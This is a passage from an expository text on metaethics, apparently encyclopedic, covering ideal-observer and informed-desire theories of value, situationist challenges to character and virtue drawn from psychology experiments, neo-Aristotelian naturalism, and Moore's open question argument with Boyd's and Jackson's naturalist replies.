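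Smith therefore ties rightness to what all rational creatures would desire. An act is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating by valid principles of reason. One candidate principle is that if a person can relieve someone's pain, doing so is to that extent desirable. Smith accepts that if no such principles are valid, every judgement that an act is right is, strictly speaking, false.

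### Circular conditions and over-informed advisers

Someone who deliberates by the principle that relieving pain is desirable will desire to relieve pain. Smith's definition may be correct, but nobody could use it to find out whether relieving pain is desirable without first knowing which principles are valid. In the extreme case, ideal conditions are defined as whatever conditions lead people to value the right things, and the schema would then be true but useless for finding out what those things are.

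Lewis, Brandt and Railton can reply that they describe the ideal conditions without using moral words. Information, imagination and efficiency in pursuing one's ends are all psychological matters. Railton does admit one "deep difficulty" with this. An interpreter generally has to assume that people are fairly rational in order to work out what they believe and want, so measurements of their rationality may depend partly on that assumption. He thinks the difficulty can be overcome but doesn't try to show how.

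Purely descriptive conditions don't guarantee acceptable results, because someone can be well informed, imaginative and cruel. Railton accepts that some people may be so constituted that unappealing things are essential to their flourishing. He would say that cruelty might be good *for* a cruel person and still be morally bad, since his account of rightness also takes the victim into account. That seems reasonable as a claim about one person's good, but it doesn't help Lewis in the same way, because his schema is supposed to cover value in general. If a whole population of imaginative sadists desired to desire cruelty, Lewis would have to say that cruelty was a value for them.

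Another problem is that even if the conditions are purely descriptive, putting people in them changes the people. Ignoring such changes is an instance of the conditional fallacy, a name the American philosopher Robert Shope introduced in 1978. Suppose that what is good for people is whatever they would want for themselves if they were fully informed. Fully informed people have no use for further information, so it would follow that information benefits no one, including people who badly need it. For example, a patient who already knows the risks of an operation doesn't need a nurse to explain them, but that is no reason to withhold the explanation from a patient who doesn't know them.

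Railton's wording avoids this. Because A and A+ may have different interests, he asks what A+ would want A to want, not what A+ wants for A+. The informed patient can want the frightened patient to hear the truth or to be spared it, and either answer makes sense as advice.

Railton admits that, even with this wording, it may be psychologically impossible for A+ to set aside his own desires when he considers A's position. In 1994 the American philosopher David Sobel suggested that a fully informed self might see the actual self as most people see the prospect of severe brain damage, and might think it better not to live at all than to live like that. Railton can reply that A+ has to consider actually being in A's place, where A's ignorance won't feel like a loss. This helps, but people can dread brain damage even if they know it won't feel like a loss afterwards.

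Railton treats these effects as a problem of measurement. Asking people about their preferences tends to change those preferences, but social scientists don't conclude that there were none to begin with. The comparison is fair but limited. A social scientist who suspects that a question changed someone's answer can ask other people in a different way and compare the results, but nobody can do this with A+.

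### One mind and many lives

To know what is best for a person, A+ seems to need to compare all the lives that person could lead, including what each would be like from the inside. Several philosophers doubt that any single mind could do this. Sobel's example is that someone who has experienced many possible first kisses can't experience another the way someone who had never kissed anyone would. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that people need certain character traits to appreciate a life from within, and that different lives call for incompatible traits. For example, a hermit's contentment may depend on not being the kind of person who enjoys parties.

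A+ could have the experiences one at a time and compare them from memory. The cold-water experiment suggests this would be unreliable, since most of the students chose to repeat the more painful of two experiences they had just had. A+ is supposed to have faultless cognitive powers, but defenders of the view would still have to explain what faultless memory of a whole life would be, and how A+ could have it without being changed by the last life remembered.

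Railton suggests building up to A+ gradually. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving, and most people would accept that prediction. A long series of such limited changes might lead to full information. This works only if the order in which people learn things doesn't affect the final result, which Railton calls "a big 'if'". Sobel's example of the kisses gives good reason to think that it does.

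Railton also points out that people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, so all of A+'s beliefs together might determine most of A+'s desires. But part of that correlation could exist because desires influence beliefs, as when people who want to be soldiers learn about armies. A shared upbringing may also shape both. These possibilities don't rule out his suggestion, but they make the correlation weak support for it.

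A more modest defence gives up on comparing whole lives. Lonnie-Plus can tell that water is better than milk without knowing what it would be like for Lonnie to be a monk. If some comparisons have no answer, the theory yields a partial ranking, in which clear fluids are better than milk but the life of a monk is neither better nor worse than the life of a musician. Many people already believe this about monks and musicians. However, the ranking will probably give no answer about the choices where people most want guidance, such as whether to have children.

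### If people would value different things

People might still disagree under ideal conditions. Two people could know the same facts about the nurse's lie, imagine them equally well, and still judge the lie differently because one cares more about comfort and the other about honesty.

Firth would have to say that the lie is neither right nor wrong, and Lewis would let each of them fall back on a narrower "we". Differences between individuals are not a problem for Railton at the first step, since he expects different things to be good for different people. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie but might not be for somebody with failing kidneys, and this difference is not a form of relativism. Railton also expects different societies to need different norms, although the general criterion of rightness stays the same.

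Smith thinks Lewis's retreat misrepresents moral disagreement. Two people who differ about Turner and Pollock may be content to say there is no accounting for taste, but when they differ about justice, each thinks that at least one of them is mistaken, and they ask for reasons. If "right" only meant "what people like me would value", two people with different dispositions could both be correct, and it would be hard to see what they were arguing about.

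Lewis replied that it would not help to "juggle terms" by counting the disposition to value genuine values as part of rationality. Smith quotes this remark and rejects it, saying that people's disposition to answer "12" when they add 7 and 5 also has to be taken for granted at some point, and that nobody infers from this that arithmetic is arbitrary.

The arithmetic example shows that a practice can rest on shared dispositions without being a matter of taste. But people who add 7 and 5 and get 13 will run into trouble when they count out apples, while a well-informed egoist who doesn't care about other people's pain needn't run into any comparable trouble. Smith has shown something about what people think they are doing when they argue about justice, though he acknowledges they could be wrong about that. He hasn't shown that the egoist is reasoning badly, so Lewis's position seems safer until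 there is some evidence of convergence.

### Why idealise at all?

All these theories assume that informed reactions have more authority than actual ones. The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 what justifies this assumption, and Sobel describes his argument in detail before answering it. Enoch compares idealisation to checking the batteries in a watch. Checking them makes sense because there is a correct time that doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, no reading could be wrong and there would be no reason to check the batteries.

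Likewise, if a person's desires make things good for that person, Enoch sees no reason to improve the desires first. He allows that theories based on informed desires give more plausible verdicts than theories based on actual desires. But a subjectivist who adopts an informed-desire theory for this reason seems to have some other way of telling which verdicts are correct.

Sobel replies that the information is meant to ensure that the desire is really for the thing in question. Someone may long to marry a high-school sweetheart without realising that they are incompatible. In a sense, that person wants a marriage that isn't available. To find out which ice cream people like best, a careful tester would have them clean their palates between samples and vary the order. Neither precaution requires the tester to know in advance which flavour should win. The procedure reveals what each flavour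 is like, and the taster's preference can still determine which is the favourite.

Enoch also argues that subjectivists must favour actual desires, because their theory starts from the idea that what is good for people shouldn't be alien to them. Sobel answers that people ask locals to recommend restaurants, and a dish doesn't feel alien to them just because they didn't want it until they heard about it. He adds that anyone rigging a theory to give convenient answers would be unlikely to choose one whose answers are so hard to find out.

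Sobel convincingly explains the role of information in a person's own good, which is all he sets out to defend. His explanation also handles Gibbard's case, because a person can know what dinner with friends is like without vividly picturing digestion. Enoch exempts from his objection philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary concept of value, as several leading subjectivists do.

But Sobel's reply doesn't extend easily to rightness. An accurate picture of the evening on the ward would include how the lie helps the patient and how it harms the family, but no instruction to weigh the two impartially. Firth and Railton add impartiality as a condition. Railton's reason is that in moral evaluation, as people ordinarily understand it, the strongest party's interests don't always prevail. That is a plausible claim about the word "moral", but it is also a view about what correct moral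 verdicts look like, and Enoch argued that idealisers need such a view before they start.

### Making things valuable or tracking their value

Even if value and ideal reactions matched perfectly, one could still ask which depends on the other. A table looks square to people with good eyesight in good light because it is square, but a joke is plausibly funny because it tends to amuse people. The Australian philosopher Mark Johnston, the third contributor to the 1989 symposium, introduced the term "response-dependent" for concepts like funniness. The British philosopher Crispin Wright similarly asked, at about the same time, whether the best moral opinions determine the moral facts or only reflect them.

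Wright thought that opinions can determine the facts only if one can describe the ideal conditions without already settling what those facts are. For colour, one can specify daylight and statistically normal eyesight. He doubted that one could do the same for morality, because a good judge of cruelty apparently needs to be morally sensitive, and who is morally sensitive is itself a moral question. This is the circularity problem again. A theorist who builds moral sensitivity into the ideal conditions can still say that ideal judges get things right, but can't say that the judges' reactions explain what being right consists in.

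Johnston later raised a difficulty about explanation. The claim that well-informed people value kindness because it is valuable sounds informative. But if "valuable" just means "such that well-informed people would value it", the claim seems to explain their disposition by citing the same disposition. A defender could accept this and say that the real explanation lies in what kindness does and how people are made.

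Railton holds roughly that view. He says that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his dehydration, his body and his tastes, and that these facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink clear fluids. He compares this with radioactive decay. If an atom has a one in five chance of decaying, a perfectly informed physicist will give odds of one in five, but the physicist's opinion doesn't make the atom decay. So on Railton's view the reactions of A+ track what is good for A, though many of the facts they track are about A's own psychology.

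This gives Railton a good answer to Enoch, since there is something for the improved watch to be right about. It also makes A+ less important. Railton remarks that if there were a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs, one could apply it directly to facts about A, without the imaginary adviser. But that would still require an explanation of why those facts amount to A's good. If the only explanation is that A+ would respond to them, the theory still needs the adviser.

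### What could be measured

Psychologists can measure some of what these theories require. They can ask people which of their desires they would rather be without, which is a rough test of what people value in Lewis's sense. They can give a randomly chosen half of a group more information and see how its members' desires change. They can also follow people like Lonnie and Tad and record who is more satisfied later.

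The ideal reactions remain counterfactual. That is not a fatal objection, since chemists know that a lump of salt would dissolve in water even if nobody ever puts it there, because they have dissolved other lumps and understand why salt dissolves. But nobody has ever observed a fully informed person, so a psychologist would have to extrapolate from the effects of small increases in information. This seems safe when the choice is between milk and water. It is much less safe when the additional information would change a person's character. Nor will any experiment show whether the right condition to extrapolate to is Lewis's vivid imagination or Firth's impartiality.

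Even the nurse's question would be hard to investigate. A hospital could ask people after their operations whether they would have wanted to know the risk, but the patients who died couldn't answer, and the survivors would be looking back on a danger they knew they had escaped. The hospital could instead ask patients beforehand how much they want to know about the risk, but until somebody tells them what this particular risk is, they can't say whether they would rather not hear about it.

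## Good character as a pattern of behaviour

On a character account, goodness is found in patterns of behaviour, such as how often a nurse lies, to whom and about what. A hospital could record this by observing the nurse for years, whereas it could never observe a fully informed patient. Lewis and Railton focused on the dispositions of the people who do the valuing, but a character account concerns the dispositions of the person being judged.

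A virtue is a good character trait, such as honesty or kindness, and a vice is a bad one. One could identify a virtue with frequently performing certain acts, or more broadly with how someone would act and feel, including in circumstances that may never arise. Another approach is to pick out virtues by what they contribute to people's welfare or to the human species' way of life.

### Counting honest acts

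Suppose the hospital divides the number of honest answers the nurse gives by the number of occasions on which the nurse could have lied. If *p*(*s*) is the probability that the nurse is honest in a situation of type *s*, and *w*(*s*) is the share of occasions that are of that type, the long-run frequency of honesty is

$$F=\sum_s w(s)\,p(s)$$

The frequency of honest answers, *F*, depends on the ward as well as on the nurse. If it is harder to be honest with patients who may die, moving the nurse to a ward where everyone recovers will raise *F* without changing the nurse's character. *F* can also be the same for a nurse who cares about patients and one who only fears dismissal. It also does not show that honest answers are better than comforting ones, which the hospital could have counted instead.

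A further difficulty is that people who are honest in one situation may not be honest in another. In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave nearly 11,000 schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. In one test, the researchers secretly copied the children's exam papers, let the children mark their own work with an answer key, and used the copies to find any changes. In others, children reported their own athletic scores or returned a puzzle box from which they could have taken a coin. The average correlation between different kinds of test was only about 0.23. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, take this to mean that resisting temptation is not a fixed characteristic, though they also cite a 1963 reanalysis by Roger Burton, who found a modest general tendency towards honesty in the same data.

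Low correlations between single tests are compatible with lasting differences between children. One exam question is a poor measure of how much history someone knows, but a hundred questions are a better one, because the accidents of each question tend to cancel out. If every pair of honesty tests correlates at *r*, the average of *k* tests correlates with the average of another *k* such tests at

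$$r_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With *r* = 0.23 and nine tests, this comes to 0.73, so the averages are fairly stable even though the single tests are not.

The American psychologist William Fleeson found a similar pattern in adults. In studies he published in 2001, people reported several times a day, for two or three weeks, how they had just been behaving on traits such as talkativeness or hard work. Most people's behaviour varied across nearly the whole range of each trait, but their averages hardly changed from one part of the study to another. Fleeson therefore describes a trait as a distribution of momentary states. In 2009, he and Patrick Gallagher combined 15 such studies, with 495 people and more than 20,000 reports, and found correlations of 0.42 to 0.56 between scores on personality questionnaires and average behaviour. This is good evidence for stable averages in traits such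 as extraversion. It is weaker evidence about virtues, because participants described their own behaviour and some may have consistently rated it too favourably.

A person's average also predicts their next act only moderately well. On the same assumptions as before, a child's average on nine honesty tests would correlate with a tenth test at only about 0.41, and adding more tests could never raise the correlation above about 0.48, the square root of 0.23. A hospital manager might be satisfied with a nurse whose average is high, but a patient who asks the nurse one question wants to know whether that answer is true.

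### Valuing honesty as a way of living

A record of past acts leaves out what the nurse would have done in other circumstances, and what the nurse felt and noticed. Schwitzgebel's *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012) includes all of this in its account of valuing something. In his example, valuing one's marriage partly means being disposed to say that one values it, being willing to put time into resolving tensions without resentment, not seriously considering an affair, and being alarmed if one's spouse seems to be losing interest. In his view, people have an attitude if their dispositions match its stereotype closely enough. The stereotype is the cluster of dispositions that ordinary people would regard as characteristic of the attitude.

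Schwitzgebel thinks personality traits have the same structure, so his account extends naturally to virtues. An honest nurse would seldom lie, but would also notice when a true sentence was misleading and feel uneasy after saying it. The desire to desire something, which Lewis describes, could be one element of such a profile. Schwitzgebel gives no special authority to what people say, or even sincerely think, about themselves. He describes a young neighbour who owned an expensive pickup truck and regretted that he couldn't afford a four-year university. If the neighbour generally put the truck first in his conduct and feelings, he valued it more than the education, whatever he might have said.

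Most people fit any such profile imperfectly. Schwitzgebel imagines Alfred, a manager who owes his career partly to an older colleague. Alfred feels grateful when the colleague looks rumpled and insecure, but resentful when the colleague looks sleek and confident. Schwitzgebel says Alfred is "kind of" grateful, and thinks that once somebody has described all of Alfred's dispositions, there is no hidden fact left to discover about whether he is grateful. One could say the same about the honesty of a nurse who is honest with everyone except frightened people.

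To apply Schwitzgebel's account, a psychologist would need diaries, interviews and observations of what people notice, as well as counts of what they do. But this evidence wouldn't show which profiles are good. Schwitzgebel doesn't offer the account as a theory of goodness, and it applies equally to people with racist attitudes and to imaginary aliens who value molybdenum over gold.

Even deciding who fits a profile can involve a judgement about what matters. People act on their dispositions reliably only in normal conditions, and Schwitzgebel allows that someone disposed to interpret colleagues charitably may fail to do so when asleep or in a foul mood. If being in a hurry is a similar excuse, a person who rushes past someone in distress may still be compassionate. Ordinary people presumably have views about which excuses are acceptable, and a psychologist could record them. But those views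 will partly reflect how much people think one ought to do for a stranger.

### Seminarians in a hurry

Darley and Batson tested the effect of hurry at Princeton Theological Seminary in December 1970. They asked students to prepare a short talk, either on the jobs that suit seminary graduates or on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps an injured stranger after a priest and a Levite have passed him by. The students then walked to another building to record it. An assistant told some that they were late, some that the people there were ready for them, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned.

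Of the 40 students in the analysis, 16 offered some help, if only by telling somebody about the man. They included 5 of the 8 students with time to spare (63%), 10 of the 22 in the middle group (45%) and 1 of the 10 who were late (10%). The groups were small, so these percentages are imprecise. The correlation between hurry and helping was −0.37. Three measures of the students' religious outlook were almost uncorrelated with helping.

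The topic of the talk made no significant difference. This result is as famous as the effect of hurry, but much less secure. Ten of the 19 students who were going to speak about the Good Samaritan helped, compared with 6 of the other 21. With so few students, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance, but the experiment could also have missed a real effect. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald made this criticism in 1975.

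Some of the hurried students had seen the man but realised only afterwards that he might have needed help. Others arrived looking anxious, and Darley and Batson suggest that they felt "conflict, rather than callousness", because they were torn between the man and the experimenter who was relying on them. Batson and other colleagues tested this idea with undergraduates in 1978 and found that hurry reduced helping mainly when the students believed the experimenter really needed them.

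The experiment shows that a small change in circumstances can greatly affect how many people help. Darley and Batson observed each student only once, so their results don't show that any one person is inconsistent. The student who stopped despite being late might have been the kindest of the 40, and might have stopped on every other day too.

### Doubts about character

The American philosophers John Doris and Gilbert Harman drew a more sweeping conclusion from such experiments, arguing against the idea that people commonly have what Doris calls global traits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), a global trait has to be stable, appearing repeatedly in similar situations, and consistent, appearing in very different ones too. A temperate person, for example, is moderate at restaurants week after week, and also at home, at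 airports and with drink.

*Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris 1998) opens with an experiment in which Alice Isen and Paula Levin planted a dime in the coin return of a public telephone. When somebody dropped papers nearby, 14 of 16 callers who had found a dime helped pick them up, compared with 1 of 25 who hadn't. Other researchers have had trouble replicating this result, though many studies have found that mood affects helping. In another experiment, people heard a crash and a woman's screams from the next room. Of the people who were alone, 70% tried to help, but only 7% of those sitting with a stranger who ignored the noise did.

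Doris and Harman argue that a compassionate person's willingness to help would not depend so much on whether they had just found a dime or were with a passive stranger. Doris concludes that "people typically lack character". He accepts that people have *local* traits, such as a reliable tendency to help when they have just found some money, but he doubts that these amount to compassion.

One reply to Doris is that people's average behaviour is stable, as Fleeson's studies suggest. Doris can accept this, because a high average requires only that someone acts well in the situations they usually meet, while a global trait requires *p*(*s*) to be high in every relevant situation, including rare and difficult ones. He also suggests that much of the regularity in people's behaviour comes from the regularity of their circumstances. Aristotle, whose ethics Doris has in mind, held that good people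 never behave viciously, which is a far stronger claim than that they behave well on average.

Other critics reinterpret the experiments. The hurried seminarians might have passed the man in the doorway out of loyalty to the experimenter, which fits Darley and Batson's own explanation. The dime study is harder to explain this way, because it is hard to think of a virtue that would stop people from picking up papers only when they hadn't found a dime. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver argued in 2005 that people in the bystander studies fear embarrassment more than they realise. This may well be right, but a strong fear of embarrassment is a trait that few people would call a virtue.

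Helping may also be more common outside the laboratory. Richard Philpot and colleagues examined 219 security-camera recordings of public conflicts in three countries, and at least one bystander intervened in 91% of them. However, each conflict had on average 16 bystanders, of whom fewer than four intervened.

Some followers of Aristotle reply that virtue lies in perceiving what a situation requires, which the experiments miss because they mostly measure actions. Doris thinks a good account of virtue should cover both perception and conduct, since few of us would admire a person whose moral perceptions were excellent but whose conduct was only average. The seminary experiment also gives this reply little support, because hurry apparently kept some students from seeing that the man might need their help.

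The most popular reply is that virtue was always supposed to be rare. Plato and Aristotle thought so, and Aristotle said most people avoid wrongdoing because of the penalties. Doris grants that the experiments are compatible with a few people being virtuous. The reply therefore protects virtue as an ideal, but anyone who relies on it can't explain most people's conduct by their virtues or discover what virtue is by observing how most people behave.

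### Traits that do good

The evidence so far does not show which traits are virtues. David Hume held that virtues are the qualities of mind that are useful or agreeable to the person who has them or to others. In *Uneasy Virtue* (2001), the American philosopher Julia Driver defines a moral virtue as a character trait that systematically produces good consequences. By this definition, one would find out whether honesty is a virtue by comparing what happens around more and less honest people over many occasions.

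On Driver's account, people can be virtuous without understanding what makes their conduct good. She thinks modest people underestimate their own merits, but that modesty is still a virtue because it reduces envy and rivalry. Aristotle, by contrast, thought that virtue requires practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about how to live.

Doris's evidence threatens this proposal less than it threatens Aristotle's. A nurse who is honest only somewhat more often than other nurses, and who fails under pressure, can still leave patients better off. But the proposal selects traits by the goodness of their effects, so it needs an account of which effects are good, and it faces the difficulties of measuring and adding up welfare. It also makes virtue depend on circumstances. Bernard Mandeville argued in the eighteenth century that private vices such as greed and vanity make a nation prosper.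 If he was right, and prosperity is good, Driver seems to have to count greed as a virtue in such a nation, unless she can show that some other effect of greed outweighs the prosperity.

### The characteristic life of human beings

Neo-Aristotelians, who develop Aristotle's ethics in modern terms, start from the observation that "good" usually means good of a certain kind, rather than from good effects. The British philosopher Peter Geach pointed out in 1956 that a brown mouse is a brown animal, but a large mouse is not a large animal. Similarly, a good tennis player who has children is not necessarily a good father. The standard for "good", like the standard for "large", seems to depend on the noun that follows it. Judith Jarvis Thomson went further and argued that it makes no sense to call a state of affairs good, since states of affairs are not a kind of thing with a standard of their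 own. That would be a serious objection to outcome accounts, although people do seem to understand the phrase "good state of affairs".

The standard for a good hammer comes from what hammers are for, but it is less clear what human beings are for. When biologists say that hearts are for pumping blood, many mean only that pumping blood helped the ancestors of today's animals survive and reproduce. This gives organs a purpose, but it doesn't obviously give one to whole people.

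Michael Thompson, an American philosopher, starts from statements such as "oak trees have deep, sturdy roots", which he calls Aristotelian categoricals. They describe how a species lives and are not statistics, so "humans have 32 teeth" is true in this sense although most humans have fewer. An oak with shallow roots is defective as an oak. The British philosopher Philippa Foot applied the same reasoning to conduct. She argued that a wolf that hunts alone is defective because wolves hunt in packs, and that human beings who lack the traits that human life requires are defective in the same sense.

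According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rosalind Hursthouse, another neo-Aristotelian, identifies four ends of human life that such traits are supposed to serve: survival, reproduction, characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of the group. An observer could study how honesty affects each of these. The ends may conflict in the nurse's case, since the lie spared the patient some distress but such lies could weaken the trust a hospital depends on. Her list provides no way to weigh one end against another.

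Categoricals such as "wolves hunt in packs" describe how a species lives and aren't statistics, so Foot and Hursthouse can agree that virtue is rare and still call it characteristic of human life. But this also means that counting how many people fit a categorical can't establish whether it is true. Fighting ideological wars, destroying the environment and caring mainly about a small circle of family and friends are all common in human history. If "wolves hunt in packs" is a true categorical, "humans fight over ideas" seems to be one too, and a person who refused to fight would be defective, like a wolf that hunts alone.

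Neo-Aristotelians usually answer that the characteristically human way to pursue any end is rationally. Wolves act on instinct, while people can ask whether they have good reason to do what others do. On this view, because fighting ideological wars isn't reasonable, it isn't part of the characteristically human way of life, however often it happens.

Whether this account works depends on what "reasonable" means. If it means efficient in achieving one's ends, an observer can test for it without making moral judgements, but an efficient warlord will count as reasonable. If it means responding to the considerations that really count in favour of an act, the warlord is not reasonable, but the word is then normative.

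Foot tried to connect reason with facts about human needs. She discusses an explorer who promised his servant never to photograph him, and kept the promise even when the man was asleep and would never have known. Foot thought he acted rationally because people need to be able to bind one another by promises, and can't live well together without that trust. This is a good answer for promises, and it rests largely on observable facts about human beings. But people in many societies have also relied on hostility to outsiders to hold their own group together. Foot could say that they would live better without it, but that is a judgement about what living well is, which the natural history of the species doesn't obviously settle.

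Some neo-Aristotelians accept this and say that the human form of life has to be described in ethical terms. John McDowell, for example, denies that human nature in the relevant sense is a subject for scientific investigation. Such philosophers can still hold that a good person is just a human organism with certain mental characteristics, so the facts about goodness remain natural ones. But they no longer expect to find those facts by scientific methods alone, and their definition may be circular, because it explains goodness in terms of the good person and the good person in terms of ethical standards. An observer who wanted to learn from wise people whether the nurse should have lied would first have to identify them, probably in part by asking people what they think about similar cases.

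## The open question argument and the ways round it

Unlike neo-Aristotelians who explain goodness by ethical standards, Bentham, Lewis and Railton try to explain it without using moral terms. Each therefore needs a reason to think that what he describes is goodness. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore argued that no such description could define "good". If asked what good is, he wrote, he would answer that "good is good, and that is the end of the matter". He thought that goodness was simple, as yellowness is, and that only things with parts, such as horses, could be defined.

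### Moore's argument

Moore later admitted, in a preface he never finished, that he had presented his argument badly. Philosophers usually reconstruct it along these lines, here for the claim that "good" means "pleasant":

1. If "good" means "pleasant", anyone who understands both words can see that whatever is pleasant is good.
2. But someone can understand both words, know that a thing is pleasant, and still wonder whether it is good.
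3. So "good" does not mean "pleasant".
4. The same goes for every other description in natural terms.
5. So goodness is not a natural property.

The question "He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" is closed, because anyone who has to ask it doesn't know what "bachelor" means. The question "The lie gave the patient a pleasant evening, but was that a good thing?" seems open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes that Henry Sidgwick had already used a form of the open question argument in passing, and that it applies equally well to "right" and "ought". Moore at first defined "right" as "productive of the most good", and only later saw that his argument threatened this definition.

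One of the definitions Moore considers, that "good" means "what we desire to desire", comes very close to Lewis's theory. On this definition, someone who asks whether it is good that we desire to desire honesty is asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire honesty. Moore thought it obvious that nobody has anything so complicated in mind. This is weak evidence, since someone can say that Ann is his second cousin without thinking about great-grandparents. Moore's better point is that people understand what it would be to doubt whether the things we desire to desire are good.

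The argument leaves open which things are good. Moore said that the greatest happiness might still be the proper end of action, but he wanted utilitarians to argue for this principle instead of deriving it from the meaning of "good". He also thought that defining "good" would make moral disputes impossible. If one philosopher defines it as "pleasant" and another as "desired", neither can contradict the other, just as two people who use "triangle" for different shapes can't disagree about triangles.

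### Whether the question is really open

The American philosopher William Frankena objected in 1939 that Moore assumes what he needs to prove. Anyone who believes that "good" means "pleasant" will think the question "It is pleasant, but is it good?" is closed, and Moore can't refute them just by calling it open.

One version of the argument avoids this objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism*, Moore's defenders can start from the more modest claim that the question *seems* open to competent speakers, which a naturalist can accept. They then argue that the best explanation is that it really is open. This version is weaker because it depends on there being no better explanation.

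One reply to the argument is that a definition can be correct without being obvious. If every correct definition were obvious, no analysis of a concept could teach anyone anything, a problem philosophers call the paradox of analysis. But people do learn from definitions. Mathematicians worked with continuous curves long before anyone had a satisfactory definition of continuity, and a student who understands the word well enough to draw examples may still need persuading that the definition is right.

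Grammar provides another example. English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", but most of them couldn't state the rule and might doubt it if a grammarian showed it to them. Perhaps people also use "good" according to a rule that they wouldn't recognise. Non-naturalists reply that the comparison fails, because competent speakers rarely disagree about which sentences are grammatical, but often disagree about what is good even when they agree about everything else. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that "good" has no definition. It means that someone defining "good" has fewer shared verdicts to test a definition against than a grammarian has for testing a rule.

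Stephen Finlay, who defends an analysis of "good" himself, objects to generalizing from "pleasant" to every other natural description. If "good" has one correct definition, there are infinitely many incorrect ones, so we should expect most proposals to fail. He is right that the failures don't refute the hypothesis that a correct definition exists. They may still count against it a little, because every proposal was bound to fail if there is no correct definition, whereas philosophers had some chance of finding one if there is.

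Expressivists and error theorists explain why the question seems open without accepting that goodness is a non-natural property.

### Identity without shared meaning

Even if "good" and "pleasant" differ in meaning, goodness and pleasure could still be one property, just as water and H2O are one substance. Moore tended not to distinguish concepts from properties. For example, he pointed out that the word "yellow" doesn't mean vibrations of light, and concluded that the vibrations merely correspond to the colour we see. A synthetic naturalist would agree about the meaning but ask why the colour couldn't still be a physical property.

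The open question argument therefore applies to analytic reductions, such as Lewis's, but not to a synthetic identity between goodness and pleasure. It also doesn't affect Sturgeon, who offers no definition, or Railton, who proposes to reform the concept rather than report what people already mean by it. Most metaethicists now think the argument fails against naturalism in general, although many think it succeeds against definitions.

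A synthetic naturalist still has to explain how "good" could refer to a natural property that speakers don't have in mind. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam provided a model in the 1970s. On their account, "water" referred to H2O long before anyone knew any chemistry, because the stuff in rivers and cups that people called "water" was H2O.

The American philosopher Richard Boyd, one of the Cornell realists, applied this model to moral words in 1988. On his theory, roughly, a word refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend over time to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. Suppose hospital staff call a strict visiting policy good because they expect patients to rest better under it. The patients become lonely, the staff notice, and they stop calling it good. If corrections like this are common enough, people will increasingly use "good" for things that meet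 human needs. Boyd thought that goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy important needs, such as friendship, cooperation and autonomy, together with whatever makes them support one another. "Good" could then refer to this cluster even when the speaker believes that goodness is obedience to God.

Boyd's theory would make the choice between reductions partly a matter of history and psychology. But many things influence what people call good or right, including the interests of slaveholders. Boyd doesn't want "right" to refer to those interests, so he requires mechanisms that make people's claims more accurate. This requirement excludes the slaveholders' interests if most of what people say about rightness is false of those interests. It is less clear that the requirement can settle whether "good" refers to pleasure, the satisfaction of needs or social cooperation, because much of what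 people say about goodness is approximately true of all three.

### Jackson's moral functionalism

The philosopher Frank Jackson thinks that moral words have definitions in natural terms, but ones much too long for anyone to recognise. He adapts a method from functionalism about the mind, which defines pain by what typically causes it and what it typically leads people to do.

The first step is to collect the platitudes of folk morality, the claims that people who use moral words generally take for granted. Some connect moral words to natural situations, such as the claim that hurting someone for fun is wrong. Others connect moral words to one another, such as the claim that if one person has a right, other people have duties. A third kind concerns motivation, for example that people who judge an act to be right usually have some inclination to do it. Since people disagree about some of these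 platitudes, Jackson relies on *mature* folk morality, which is what our present morality would become after we had criticised it thoroughly and removed its inconsistencies.

The next step is to write all this as one long sentence, *M*(right, wrong, good, …), and replace each moral word with a variable, which leaves *M*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …). Finally, one looks for natural properties that make the resulting sentence true. If exactly one set of properties does so, the property in the first place is rightness. An act *a* is right, then, if and only if

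$$\exists x_1\ldots\exists x_n\,\big[\,a \text{ has } x_1 \;\wedge\; \forall y_1\ldots\forall y_n\,\big(M(y_1,\ldots,y_n)\leftrightarrow (y_1=x_1\wedge\ldots\wedge y_n=x_n)\big)\big]$$

The part after the first "and" means that only these properties fit the sentence. The definition contains no moral words, because variables have replaced them.

Michael Smith worries that more than one set of properties will fit the platitudes. If the only platitudes about colour were that orange lies between red and yellow, green between yellow and blue, and so on round the colour circle, they would still be true if every colour were moved along one place. Platitudes that only connect moral words to one another have the same weakness, so Jackson depends heavily on those that mention natural situations. Non-naturalists reply that if those platitudes are substantial enough to determine what "right" refers to,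 one can ask an open question about them too. This reply is not very convincing about hurting people for fun, but it is more convincing about whether the nurse may lie to spare a patient distress, and *M* has to cover cases of that kind for the definition to be useful on the ward.

Nobody knows yet what mature folk morality contains, and a survey of present opinion wouldn't reveal it. People would have to arrive at it by arguing about morality, or someone would have to predict where their arguments would end. Jackson hopes they would end in the same place for everyone, and accepts that if they didn't, "right" would refer to different properties for different people. So his theory makes rightness a natural property but provides no way to identify that property before reasoning about morality.

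### From supervenience to identity

Jackson has another argument for naturalism that doesn't rely on platitudes. It starts from supervenience, the thesis that there is no moral difference without a natural difference. Take every possible wrong act and write down its complete natural description. The bank manager's embezzlement has the description *N*₁, some cruel prank has *N*₂, and so on, perhaps without end. By supervenience, any act that fits one of these descriptions must be wrong. And every wrong act fits one of them, since the list includes them all. If *W* is wrongness and *N* is the property of fitting at least one description on the list, it follows that

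$$\Box\,\forall x\,(Wx\leftrightarrow Nx),\qquad N = N_1\vee N_2\vee N_3\vee\ldots$$

Jackson then adds the premise that properties which necessarily belong to exactly the same things are one property:

$$\Box\,\forall x\,(Fx\leftrightarrow Gx)\;\rightarrow\;F=G$$

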